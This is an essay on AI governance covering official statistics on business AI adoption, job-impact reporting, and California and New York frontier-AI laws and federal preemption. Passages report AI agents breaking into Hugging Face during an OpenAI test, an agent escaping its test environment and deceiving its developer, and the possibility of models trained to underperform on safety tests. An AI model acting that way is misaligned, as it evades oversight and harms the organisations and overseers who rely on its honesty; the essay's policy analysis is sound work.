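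Outside research centers can check both the companies and the officials. New York helps pay for Empire AI, a computing center that universities in the state share. It wasn't set up to test frontier models, but academics with their own chips can study openly published models without asking a developer for anything. They can also keep publishing if a government tells its own testers to stop. For unreleased models, they would need a developer's permission, as METR did, unless the law gave them access.

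Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build up private testing firms, which Britain's accreditation service could certify. This would spread expertise beyond one office, though firms that developers pay have a reason to please them. Whittlestone and Clark accepted that governments would contract out some of the work, but wanted officials to set the objectives and keep the data and core tools. Otherwise a government could pay for years of monitoring without any of its own staff knowing how to do it.

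## Official statistics on who uses AI

Several statistical offices now ask businesses whether they use AI. Statistical offices already have permanent staff and decades of experience handling companies' confidential data, both of which the new AI testing centers are still building up. Officials can learn what AI can do and who builds it from model tests and data center maps, but many possible rules would apply to the hospitals, banks and employers that use it. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to count AI systems in each sector partly for this reason.

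Statistics on AI use help officials decide where to look first. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of US Census Bureau data, finds that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. A health department that could inspect only one of these groups would probably start with outpatient providers, unless it thought AI errors in nursing and residential care did more than twice as much harm.

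Officials also need to know how many people a failure would affect. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, the Census Bureau's figures showed that about a fifth of American businesses used some kind of AI, but not how many depended on that model, because the Bureau's main question doesn't cover whose AI a business uses.

### What the statistical offices ask

The US Census Bureau runs the most frequent of the official surveys. Its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data* describes a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees, split into six panels. Each panel answers once every 12 weeks for a year, so a different panel of about 200,000 businesses gets the questions every two weeks. From November 2025 until October 2026, the Bureau asked each business whether it had used AI "in any of its business functions" in the previous two weeks.

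The survey is voluntary, according to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, and most businesses don't respond. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the response rate at around 10% for the winter of 2025–26, or about 117,000 businesses. Two years earlier it was about 16%.

A 10% response still gives the Bureau some 20,000 answers every two weeks. If those businesses were a simple random sample, the margin of error would be only about half a percentage point. A bigger problem is that businesses that answer may differ from those that don't. If 18% of respondents use AI, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 2% to 92%, depending on the businesses that didn't answer. Neither extreme is plausible, and the Bureau weights the answers to resemble the whole economy, but a larger sample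 wouldn't solve this problem.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of businesses with at least 10 employees. National offices in 32 countries carry it out, so response rates vary. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), businesses get a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and say whether they use any of them for any purpose. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* puts the share that used AI at 20% in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania.

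Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) includes AI in a voluntary survey that it sends every two weeks to about 39,000 businesses, roughly a quarter of which usually answer. Businesses choose from a list of AI technologies, and in late September 2025, 23% said they used at least one, up from 9% two years earlier. The survey leaves out banks and insurers, which is a serious gap because finance is one of the heaviest users of AI in the American data. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is a separate British survey with more detailed questions, such as how often staff use AI and how businesses expect their workforce to change by 2030.

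| Source | Who answers | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Businesses with employees, except farms | Any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0% (two weeks to November 1, 2026) |
| Eurostat | Businesses with at least 10 employees | Any of eight technologies | 20% (2025) |
| ONS | British businesses outside finance and some other sectors | Any technology on a list | 23% (September 2025) |
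| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The business actively uses AI | 69% (published in early 2026) |
| Ramp | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% (mid-2026) |

### Why the answers run from 20% to 90%

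Some of the differences come from who is covered. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that 36% of respondents to the survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm, work for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which issues company credit cards, only has data on its own customers' payments. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. That fits Ramp's figure of 55.9%, but businesses that use Ramp may well be quicker than others to buy new software.

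The largest differences may come from whether a survey counts businesses or workers. Suppose a small economy has 100 firms and 1,000 workers, and the only firms that use AI are ten large ones that employ 600 people in total. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 60% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it.

adoption by firms = firms that use AI ÷ all firms = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

adoption by employment = workers at firms that use AI ÷ all workers = 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%

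The second figure, 60%, is the share of workers whose employers use AI, which is easy to mistake for the share who use it themselves. If only a quarter of the large firms' staff use AI, 15% of all workers do. If another 40 people at the small firms use chatbots on their own accounts, the share rises to 19%. All four figures are correct, and a regulator might need any of them. For example, inspectors would have 10 firms to visit, but a law requiring employers to tell staff about the company's use of AI would produce 600 notices.

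The gap is smaller in the real American data because many large firms don't report using AI either. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI that same winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. By early October 2026, the average adoption rate over six surveys was about 41% for businesses with at least 250 employees and 23% for those with one to four.

Weighting also explains much of why surveys of executives give higher figures than official ones, according to the St. Louis Fed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries used AI, but their executives personally used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

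### What happened when the question changed

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses only about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a law firm that used AI to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025.

Several early papers wrongly concluded from the low official figures that businesses were adopting AI slowly, while surveys of workers found that 35–40% used it on the job. Economists at the St. Louis Fed checked this against data from Europe, where Eurostat records both AI use in production and AI use for any purpose. On average across European countries, five times as many businesses used AI for any purpose as used it in production. About 7% of American businesses reported using AI in production in early 2025,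 so the same ratio would put their total use at around 34%.

When the Bureau broadened its question to "any of its business functions", the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%. This is strong evidence that the old wording had missed a lot of AI use, since new adoption in those few weeks can explain hardly any of the rise. But 17% is still half of what the European ratio implied. Part of the remaining gap may come from Eurostat's list of technologies, which can remind people of software they don't think of as AI.

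The Census Bureau adopted a better survey question about business use of AI, but the new figures can't be compared with those from 2023 to 2025. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change for that reason. Ramp supported it, arguing that much of AI's value is in back-office work. Both had a point, and the Bureau could have met the economist's objection by asking both the old and new questions for a while.

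Eleven months later, the question changed again, this time for political reasons. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers official reports and other non-statutory documents, and it defines the new term exactly as federal law defines AI (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

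Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports on a new survey question that the Bureau began using on October 19. It asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI", adds that this was formerly called AI, and gives examples such as "virtual SI agents for customer service". Respondents don't usually consult federal definitions, so a shop owner with a simple chatbot might reasonably be unsure how to answer.

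The new wording seems to have had little effect on the headline figure so far. Kent Applied's table of the Bureau's results shows 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The initial fall of 0.4 points is well within the usual variation, since the figure fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 without any change to the survey.

According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), the share of businesses answering "do not know" has risen to 13.9%, and nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. If all the businesses that gave this answer used AI, the true share using it would be nearly 39% instead of 25%.

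The Bureau could have measured the effect by giving half of one panel the old wording and half the new. With about 10,000 answers to each version, it could have detected a difference of a little over one percentage point within two weeks, again treating the answers as a random sample. It would presumably have needed an exemption from the order.

### What developers can see

AI companies have information about their customers that no survey covers. Since February 2025, the Anthropic Economic Index has used software to sort large samples of conversations with Claude into tasks from the US Labor Department's database of occupations. In the first report, software work and writing made up nearly half of all use. The September 2025 report found that businesses connecting their own software to Claude handed over whole tasks in 77% of cases, compared with about half for users of the chat app.

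OpenAI published a similar study that month, *How People Use ChatGPT*, written with outside economists including David Deming, who is also one of the St. Louis Fed's authors. It found that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. It covered only consumer accounts, leaving out the business subscriptions that a labor regulator would care about most.

This kind of data is much more detailed than a yes or no answer every 12 weeks, and it doesn't depend on companies remembering what they did. But it leaves out non-users. Anthropic can count how many people ask Claude about contracts, but not how many law firms have never tried it. Each developer sees only its own customers and decides what to publish. A developer that wants customers to think its product is indispensable may prefer some findings to others, and outsiders can't check the conversations.

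| Kind of use | What an employer can report | What a developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks a chatbot about a patient from a private account | Nothing, if the nurse keeps it quiet | The question, but usually not the employer |
| A clinic buys scheduling software with AI inside | Perhaps nothing, if the seller doesn't mention it | The software company, but not the clinic |
| An insurer runs 500 agents that process claims | One "yes" | How much computing they use, but not always what happens to the claims |
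| A bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers | One "yes" | Nothing |

Official surveys can capture some of workers' informal use of AI by asking about it directly. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau added questions about what workers did with AI. Workers used it in 23% of businesses, but only 18% said the business itself did, so at least 5% of businesses had staff using AI without reporting any use by the business. The true share is probably higher, because a manager filled in the form and may not have known about all the staff's use.

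Surveying workers directly avoids relying on managers' answers. The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, reports that about a fifth of Europeans aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work. The figure comes from Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026), or the surveys behind it, which cover individuals as well as businesses. Worker surveys are less useful for counting AI agents, which may work without any employee watching.

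Agents are probably the most serious gap in these statistics for a regulator. Adoption could stay at 25% while those businesses went from using AI to draft emails to letting it approve loans. A statistical office could ask whether AI makes decisions without a person's approval, and developers could report how much of their computing goes to long-running agents, broken down by customers' industry. Neither figure would be perfect, but together they would show a change that the current American question doesn't measure.

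### Counting the effect on jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. The answers were almost the same two years earlier and varied little by business size.

This is good evidence that AI hadn't caused mass layoffs by early 2026. It is weaker evidence about the number of jobs, because each company counts once, whether it cut one post or ten thousand. A business may also have stopped hiring graduates without thinking of this as a decrease. And since the survey ended in February, the share of businesses using AI has risen by about seven percentage points.

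Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no impact on employment over the previous three years, but on average they predicted that it would cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Across the roughly 135 million private-sector jobs in the US, that would mean more than 900,000 fewer jobs. Employees at similar firms expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that businesses that used AI in more functions, or invested more in building it into their operations, were more likely to report cutting jobs. After accounting for this, it found no significant link between job cuts and how widely workers used AI in their own tasks. These findings are correlations, and few businesses reported cuts, but they imply that counting chatbot users is a poor way to predict layoffs and that officials might look instead at how businesses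 use and invest in AI.

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

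New York already has a simpler reporting requirement. Since March 2025, employers filing the state's required notice of a mass layoff have had to say whether automation or AI contributed to it. For many months, no employer said yes. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but companies also have little reason to volunteer a cause that invites bad publicity, and officials cannot easily prove them wrong. The Hawley-Warner bill would have the same weakness. Companies could also overstate AI's role when AI stocks are doing well, since a company cutting jobs because of weak sales might prefer to tell investors that AI had made it more efficient.

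A statistical office could link its survey to payroll records, which the government already has, and compare businesses that adopt AI with similar ones that don't. This wouldn't rely on employers to explain the causes of job losses, but it isn't conclusive either, because growing businesses may adopt AI sooner, which would hide some of the losses.

Developers are less able than employers to report job losses, because they can see that a customer has automated a task but not what happened to the person who used to do it. The reports on automated research that New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would require cover only a tiny part of the labor market.

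### Whether any rule rests on these figures

No binding rule on AI appears to have relied on official adoption statistics so far. When a rule depends on how many people use a product, as China's rule on human-like AI does, officials get the number from the company. Governments have mostly used official statistics to promote AI. The EU aims for 75% of its businesses to use AI, cloud computing or data analysis by 2030, and it measures progress with Eurostat's survey. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told agencies to study AI's effect on jobs using data they already had, including the Census Bureau's survey.

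The EU's AI Act offers the best opportunity to use official statistics in regulation. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses of AI to the Act's high-risk list and requires it to consider how widely people already use a system or are likely to. Eurostat's figures could support such a decision, although its categories are broad. For example, 31% of European businesses that use AI use it for "organization of business processes", which could cover both software that schedules meetings and software that ranks employees.

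Surveys might also give officials some warning. At the start of 2025, around 9% of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The following winter, businesses' answers implied that 22% would be using it within six months, and in late July 21.8% were. Six months' notice is useful to an agency that can write rules, but these forecasts only cover whether businesses will use AI, and the harm depends on what they use it for.

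A legislature could go further and let a statistic trigger a rule automatically. American law already does this with the unemployment rate. In some states, jobless workers get extra weeks of benefits when the rate passes a set level. If a law had required companies to audit their AI systems once 15% of businesses used AI, the requirement would have taken effect in November 2025 because the Census Bureau reworded its question. Such a law would need to specify the question's exact wording, or require the Bureau to run the old and new questions side by side before results from the new one could trigger the rule.

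## Whether monitoring leads to regulation or takes its place

Official statistics don't seem to have led to any binding rule on AI so far. The state disclosure laws are a better test of whether monitoring leads to regulation, because many of their supporters see them as preparation for stronger laws. For example, Ziosi and others call California's SB 53 a "critical first step" that will inform later policies. Critics think disclosure laws will instead delay binding rules, because politicians can say they have dealt with AI and so face less pressure.

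### What each prediction implies

If disclosure is a first step toward regulation, stricter proposals would likely follow within a year or two. They would reuse the first law's definitions and offices, draw on the reports companies have filed, and take less time to prepare. If disclosure takes the place of regulation, legislators and companies would likely cite the existing law as a reason to wait, and legislators would not revive the provisions they dropped to pass it.

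Disclosure laws might also have little effect on whether regulation follows. Politicians may instead act when something frightening happens, in which case new proposals would come soon after incidents and draw little on company filings.

### California since the 2024 veto

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for serious dangers, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut the models down. Much of Silicon Valley criticized it, including OpenAI, Google and Hugging Face, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he didn't want a law without an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He announced that leading experts would help provide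 that analysis (Governor of California, 2024).

The experts' work became the California Report of June 2025, which doesn't mention a kill switch. Three weeks later Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, expanded SB 53 to follow the report's advice on transparency (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Governor of California (2025) announced the signing of SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

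Legislators weakened the bill before Newsom signed it. The California State Assembly committee's analysis lists more than a dozen changes made in response to opponents, such as cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Newsom returned to the subject on September 18, 2026, two months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. In the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave state agencies until November 16 to advise him on four changes to the law:

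- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs;
- having verifiers check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models;
- making developers report a range of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that some of the rules came from a bill Newsom had vetoed.

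The state published its recommendations on November 18, and they go further than his questions. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

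Several things that opponents had removed from SB 53 came back in these recommendations 14 months later.

| What legislators changed in SB 53 in 2025 | What the state recommended in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030 | Independent testing and verification throughout training, development and use |
| Limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm | Wider incident reporting |
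| Raised the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million | Heavy spending on AI research would also make a developer large, whatever its revenue |

This is good evidence against the prediction that a disclosure law ends the argument. So far these are only recommendations, though Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on them. Newsom didn't name the four, but Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

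Newsom also plans an executive order that would let agencies start their administrative work before any of these bills pass, which would shorten regulatory lag.

The next governor, Xavier Becerra, will largely decide what happens. In September he wouldn't commit to Newsom's ideas, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). By November he had won the election, and his endorsement in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) promised quick work with the legislature on standards, independent verification and "real shutdown authority". In the same collection, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Developers will care a lot about that decision, because a verifier that depends on them for work has a reason to be lenient.

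When a new law would take effect is also uncertain. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would therefore take effect in January 2028, though a special session could bring that forward. Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

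### New York's second bill

New York legislators introduced RAISE Act 2.0 to strengthen the state's RAISE Act two months before the original act's duties begin on January 1, 2027, and so before it had produced any mandatory reports.

According to StateScoop, the second bill would make developers hire independent examiners licensed by the state. Developers would also have to tell the state within 72 hours about significant increases in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. The state's DIGIT office could limit the computing power a developer uses, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Like California's recommendations, the bill goes well beyond disclosure and is not law.

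| State | Step | Date | Months since the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes experts | September 29, 2024 | |
| California | The experts publish their report | June 17, 2025 | 8.6 |
| California | Newsom signs SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | 3.4 |
| California | SB 53's duties begin | January 1, 2026 | 3.1 |
| California | Newsom orders new recommendations | September 18, 2026 | 8.6 |
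| California | The state publishes them | November 18, 2026 | 2.0 |
| New York | Legislators introduce the RAISE Act | March 2025 | |
| New York | The governor signs it | December 2025 | 9 |
| New York | The governor signs an amended version | March 2026 | 3 |
| New York | Legislators introduce RAISE Act 2.0 | October 2026 | 7 |
| New York | The first act's duties begin | January 1, 2027 | 2 |

California's second round of expert advice took two months, compared with almost nine for the first. That fits the first-step prediction, since the second group could build on the California Report and an existing law. But the second group also had a narrower task, with four specific questions to answer rather than a general approach to work out, and the public was already alarmed. The table leaves out the most important interval, the time from proposals to law, because nobody knows how long either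 state will take.

### What the filings contributed

New York has no filings yet, so they can't have contributed anything. California's filings may have contributed in ways that outsiders can't see. The state consulted the Office of Emergency Services, which receives large developers' confidential risk summaries, among others about the November recommendations.

The public reasons for acting came from outside the monitoring. In his order, Newsom cites people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products, AI agents hacking other companies, and industry leaders calling for a slower pace. California officials had decided that SB 53 didn't even require a report on the Hugging Face break-in.

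Kuang adds that a researcher set off a panic in early September by resigning from Anthropic and warning that AI could "kill all humans". Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the New York bill, told StateScoop that this had made AI risk almost a kitchen-table subject. SB 53 protects some employees who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in their own company, but it doesn't mention those who go public, as the researcher did with perhaps the most influential warning of the year.

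Politics also mattered. Newsom, whom Kuang describes as a likely presidential contender in 2028, has presented California's plans as a contrast with President Trump's approach.

SB 53 did help in another way, by giving Newsom a law to amend. Three of his four questions to the agencies rely on things SB 53 created or defined, such as safety frameworks and critical safety incidents. The agencies didn't have to work out first which companies to cover. The narrow definition of an incident also gave critics a specific failure to point to. Britain has no such law, and in November 2026 its prime minister was still proposing rapid incident reporting, which California already required for a few kinds of incident. The comparison is rough because the two governments differ in many other ways.

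OpenAI's change of position is harder to interpret. It opposed SB 53, but on August 21, 2026 it became the first major AI lab to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to better protect their systems against models that try to get around security controls.

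Most of what OpenAI requested is more monitoring, and it would keep the definition of an incident narrow. The definition would cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information, but not an agent that escaped its test environment and deceived only its own developer. OpenAI's published request also didn't include outside audits or a state power to shut models down. A company might ask for more monitoring because it now accepts that it needs stricter regulation, or because it hopes that better monitoring will make stricter regulation seem unnecessary. Either way, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that reporting duties are too burdensome.

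The incidents seem to explain when the two states acted. The disclosure law partly explains how quickly California could specify what it wanted, but the contents of the reports explain very little so far.

### The charge that asking for evidence is a way to stall

California may have lost time in 2024, even if stricter proposals came quickly in 2026. Casper and his co-authors argued in 2025 that demanding evidence is a well-known way to delay regulation, as happened with tobacco and oil. The tactic works because the request sounds reasonable. The companies that benefit from the delay also hold much of the evidence, and because nobody can say exactly how much is enough, an opponent can ask for more each time researchers provide some.

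A high standard of evidence is also easier to meet for some risks than for others. Researchers can document a chatbot's biased answers by collecting a few thousand of them, but they can't collect examples of a disaster that has never happened. A government that insists on observed harm will therefore tend to neglect the dangers that would be worst.

Casper and his co-authors object to demanding strong evidence before any regulation, but they support disclosure requirements. Their argument counts against disclosure laws only if passing one uses up time or political will that would otherwise have gone into a binding law. The best example of this is California, where Newsom vetoed a binding bill, partly because it lacked an empirical basis, and signed a disclosure law a year later.

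Wiener wrote both bills and, according to Pho, now thinks Newsom should have signed the first, SB 1047. From January 2025, it would have required developers to be able to shut down new models, and from January 2026, to hire auditors. If California passes equivalent duties in 2027 and they start in January 2028, the shutdown duty will begin three years later than it would have under SB 1047, and the audit duty two years later.

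SB 1047 would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that definition better than SB 53's, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased.

It isn't clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. A company can use an off switch only once it knows something is wrong, and OpenAI hadn't connected its test to the attack by the time Hugging Face stopped it. An auditor might have noticed earlier that the test environment was insecure. Wiener also has the benefit of hindsight, since in July 2025 he said SB 53 "strikes the right balance", though he was promoting the bill then and legislators hadn't yet made the September cuts.

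### The case for starting with transparency

By 2025 California couldn't realistically choose SB 1047 over SB 53. Governor Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill, and Winshell reported that industry lobbying weakened even SB 53. If legislators had insisted on audits and a shutdown duty, Newsom might well have vetoed that bill too, leaving the state with no law to amend in 2026. I find this a persuasive defense of SB 53, though not of Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

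Rishi Bommasani and a large group of co-authors argued more generally in *Science* in July 2025 that policy should rest on evidence and also help produce it. They suggested, for instance, encouraging tests before release, requiring more transparency, tracking harm afterwards and protecting outside researchers. On this view, a shortage of evidence is a reason to legislate. One of the co-authors, Alondra Nelson, later advised California on its November 2026 recommendations. She is only one person, but her example shows that someone can ask for evidence and then support strict rules once it arrives.

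AEI defends mandated transparency by arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. SB 1047 is some evidence for this, because falling training costs would soon have let dangerous models fall below its cost threshold. The argument is weaker for duties that don't depend on technical details, such as a requirement to be able to turn a model off, which will probably make as much sense in 2030 as it did in 2024.

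Calling transparency a starting point also leaves open when the next step should come. If nobody decides that in advance, opponents of regulation can always say it is too early.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A legislature can include an advance trigger in a monitoring law, so that a specified duty takes effect without another vote if monitoring produces a specified finding. In 2024, Bommasani and 16 co-authors called for something similar, a blueprint that would match possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses.

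For example, a law might give a developer 60 days to meet a set standard for protecting a model's weights if a state-approved tester finds that the model can take over a network like AISI's Zero Energy without human help. The law would have to specify the test, who runs it, what the developer must then do and how it can appeal.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a trigger like this, because it imposes very little burden if the danger never comes. It also removes the wait for new legal authority, which was the longest step in the earlier calculation of regulatory lag. Once the tester reports a result, people would mostly argue about whether the test was sound, which is easier to settle than whether to regulate AI at all.

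Triggers can fail because of how legislators word them. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident triggers a duty to report, but state officials read the law as not covering the first major break-in by AI agents. Legislators had narrowed the definition of "critical safety incident" a year earlier to answer the bill's opponents, who can be expected to seek similar changes to any trigger for a more expensive duty.

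Uncertain measurements are a more technical problem. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving had a wide confidence interval. Such uncertainty could make it hard to apply a law that, for example, required an outside audit once progress had doubled in speed.

| Figure the law uses | Value | Does the duty start? | What the developer gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 1.5 | No | Keeping data scarce, so that the interval stays wide |
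| Central estimate | 1.9 | No, but only just | Disputing the method |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.8 | Yes | Sharing better data, if this would bring the upper end below 2 |

The upper end of the estimated range seems best for a light duty such as an audit, because it gives the developer, who has most of the data, a reason to share it. A false alarm would do much more damage if the duty were to stop training, so the central estimate or even the lower end might be better in that case.

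Developers might also avoid the test, or train a model to do badly on it. The state would therefore need its own tester and a right to access the model, and few governments have both.

Legislators can also change their minds before a trigger takes effect. The simplest trigger is a date, which requires no finding. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators deleted the requirement. The EU postponed many of its AI Act duties days before some of them were due to begin. Illinois still plans to require audits from January 2028, which will be another test of whether legislators keep to such dates.

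RAISE Act 2.0 would require developers to report a large increase in risk, and DIGIT would then decide whether to limit their computing power. This is better than a trigger if nobody foresaw the danger, because officials can respond to things that aren't on a list, but worse if officials are reluctant to act. A law could use both, with automatic audits and a discretionary power to limit computing.

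### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government could override all of these state plans. In 2025, President Trump's main spending bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation, as Government Technology reported when the California Report came out. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, eight days before Wiener announced the expanded SB 53. If the moratorium had become law, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53.

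In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses lists California's laws among its targets and expects the federal government to resist any binding safety requirement. The order also told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The president can't cancel a state law by himself; that would take a court ruling, a valid agency rule or an act of Congress.

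The effect of an act of Congress would depend on its form.

| Federal law | State disclosure laws | Stricter state rules |
|---|---|---|
| A floor, which sets minimum duties | Stay in force | Allowed |
| A ceiling, which sets one national disclosure standard | Give way to the national standard | Banned |
| A moratorium with no national standard | Banned | Banned |

A federal ceiling would bar states from adopting stricter rules, however alarming the disclosures were, so disclosure would take the place of regulation by law, as the critics predicted. A moratorium would be worse, because states would lose both the information and the power to act on it. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a floor, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

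Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*, reports that OpenAI now supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that could become the basis of a national standard. That standard could be either a minimum that states may exceed or a limit on what they may require. Companies reasonably object to following fifty different laws, and California's legislators seem to share this concern on a smaller scale, since SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from regulating frontier models. But a national minimum with one shared reporting form would avoid much of the compliance cost and still let states go further.

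Disclosure laws are vulnerable to free speech challenges. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, because those parts probably violated the companies' right to free speech. An AI developer could make a similar argument against having to publish a safety framework, though it might lose, since a framework is more factual than an opinion about what counts as hate speech. The argument wouldn't apply to a binding rule such as a duty to keep a working off switch, which doesn't require a company to say anything. A legislature that wants both kinds of duty can reduce the risk by providing that if a court strikes one down, the others stay in force.
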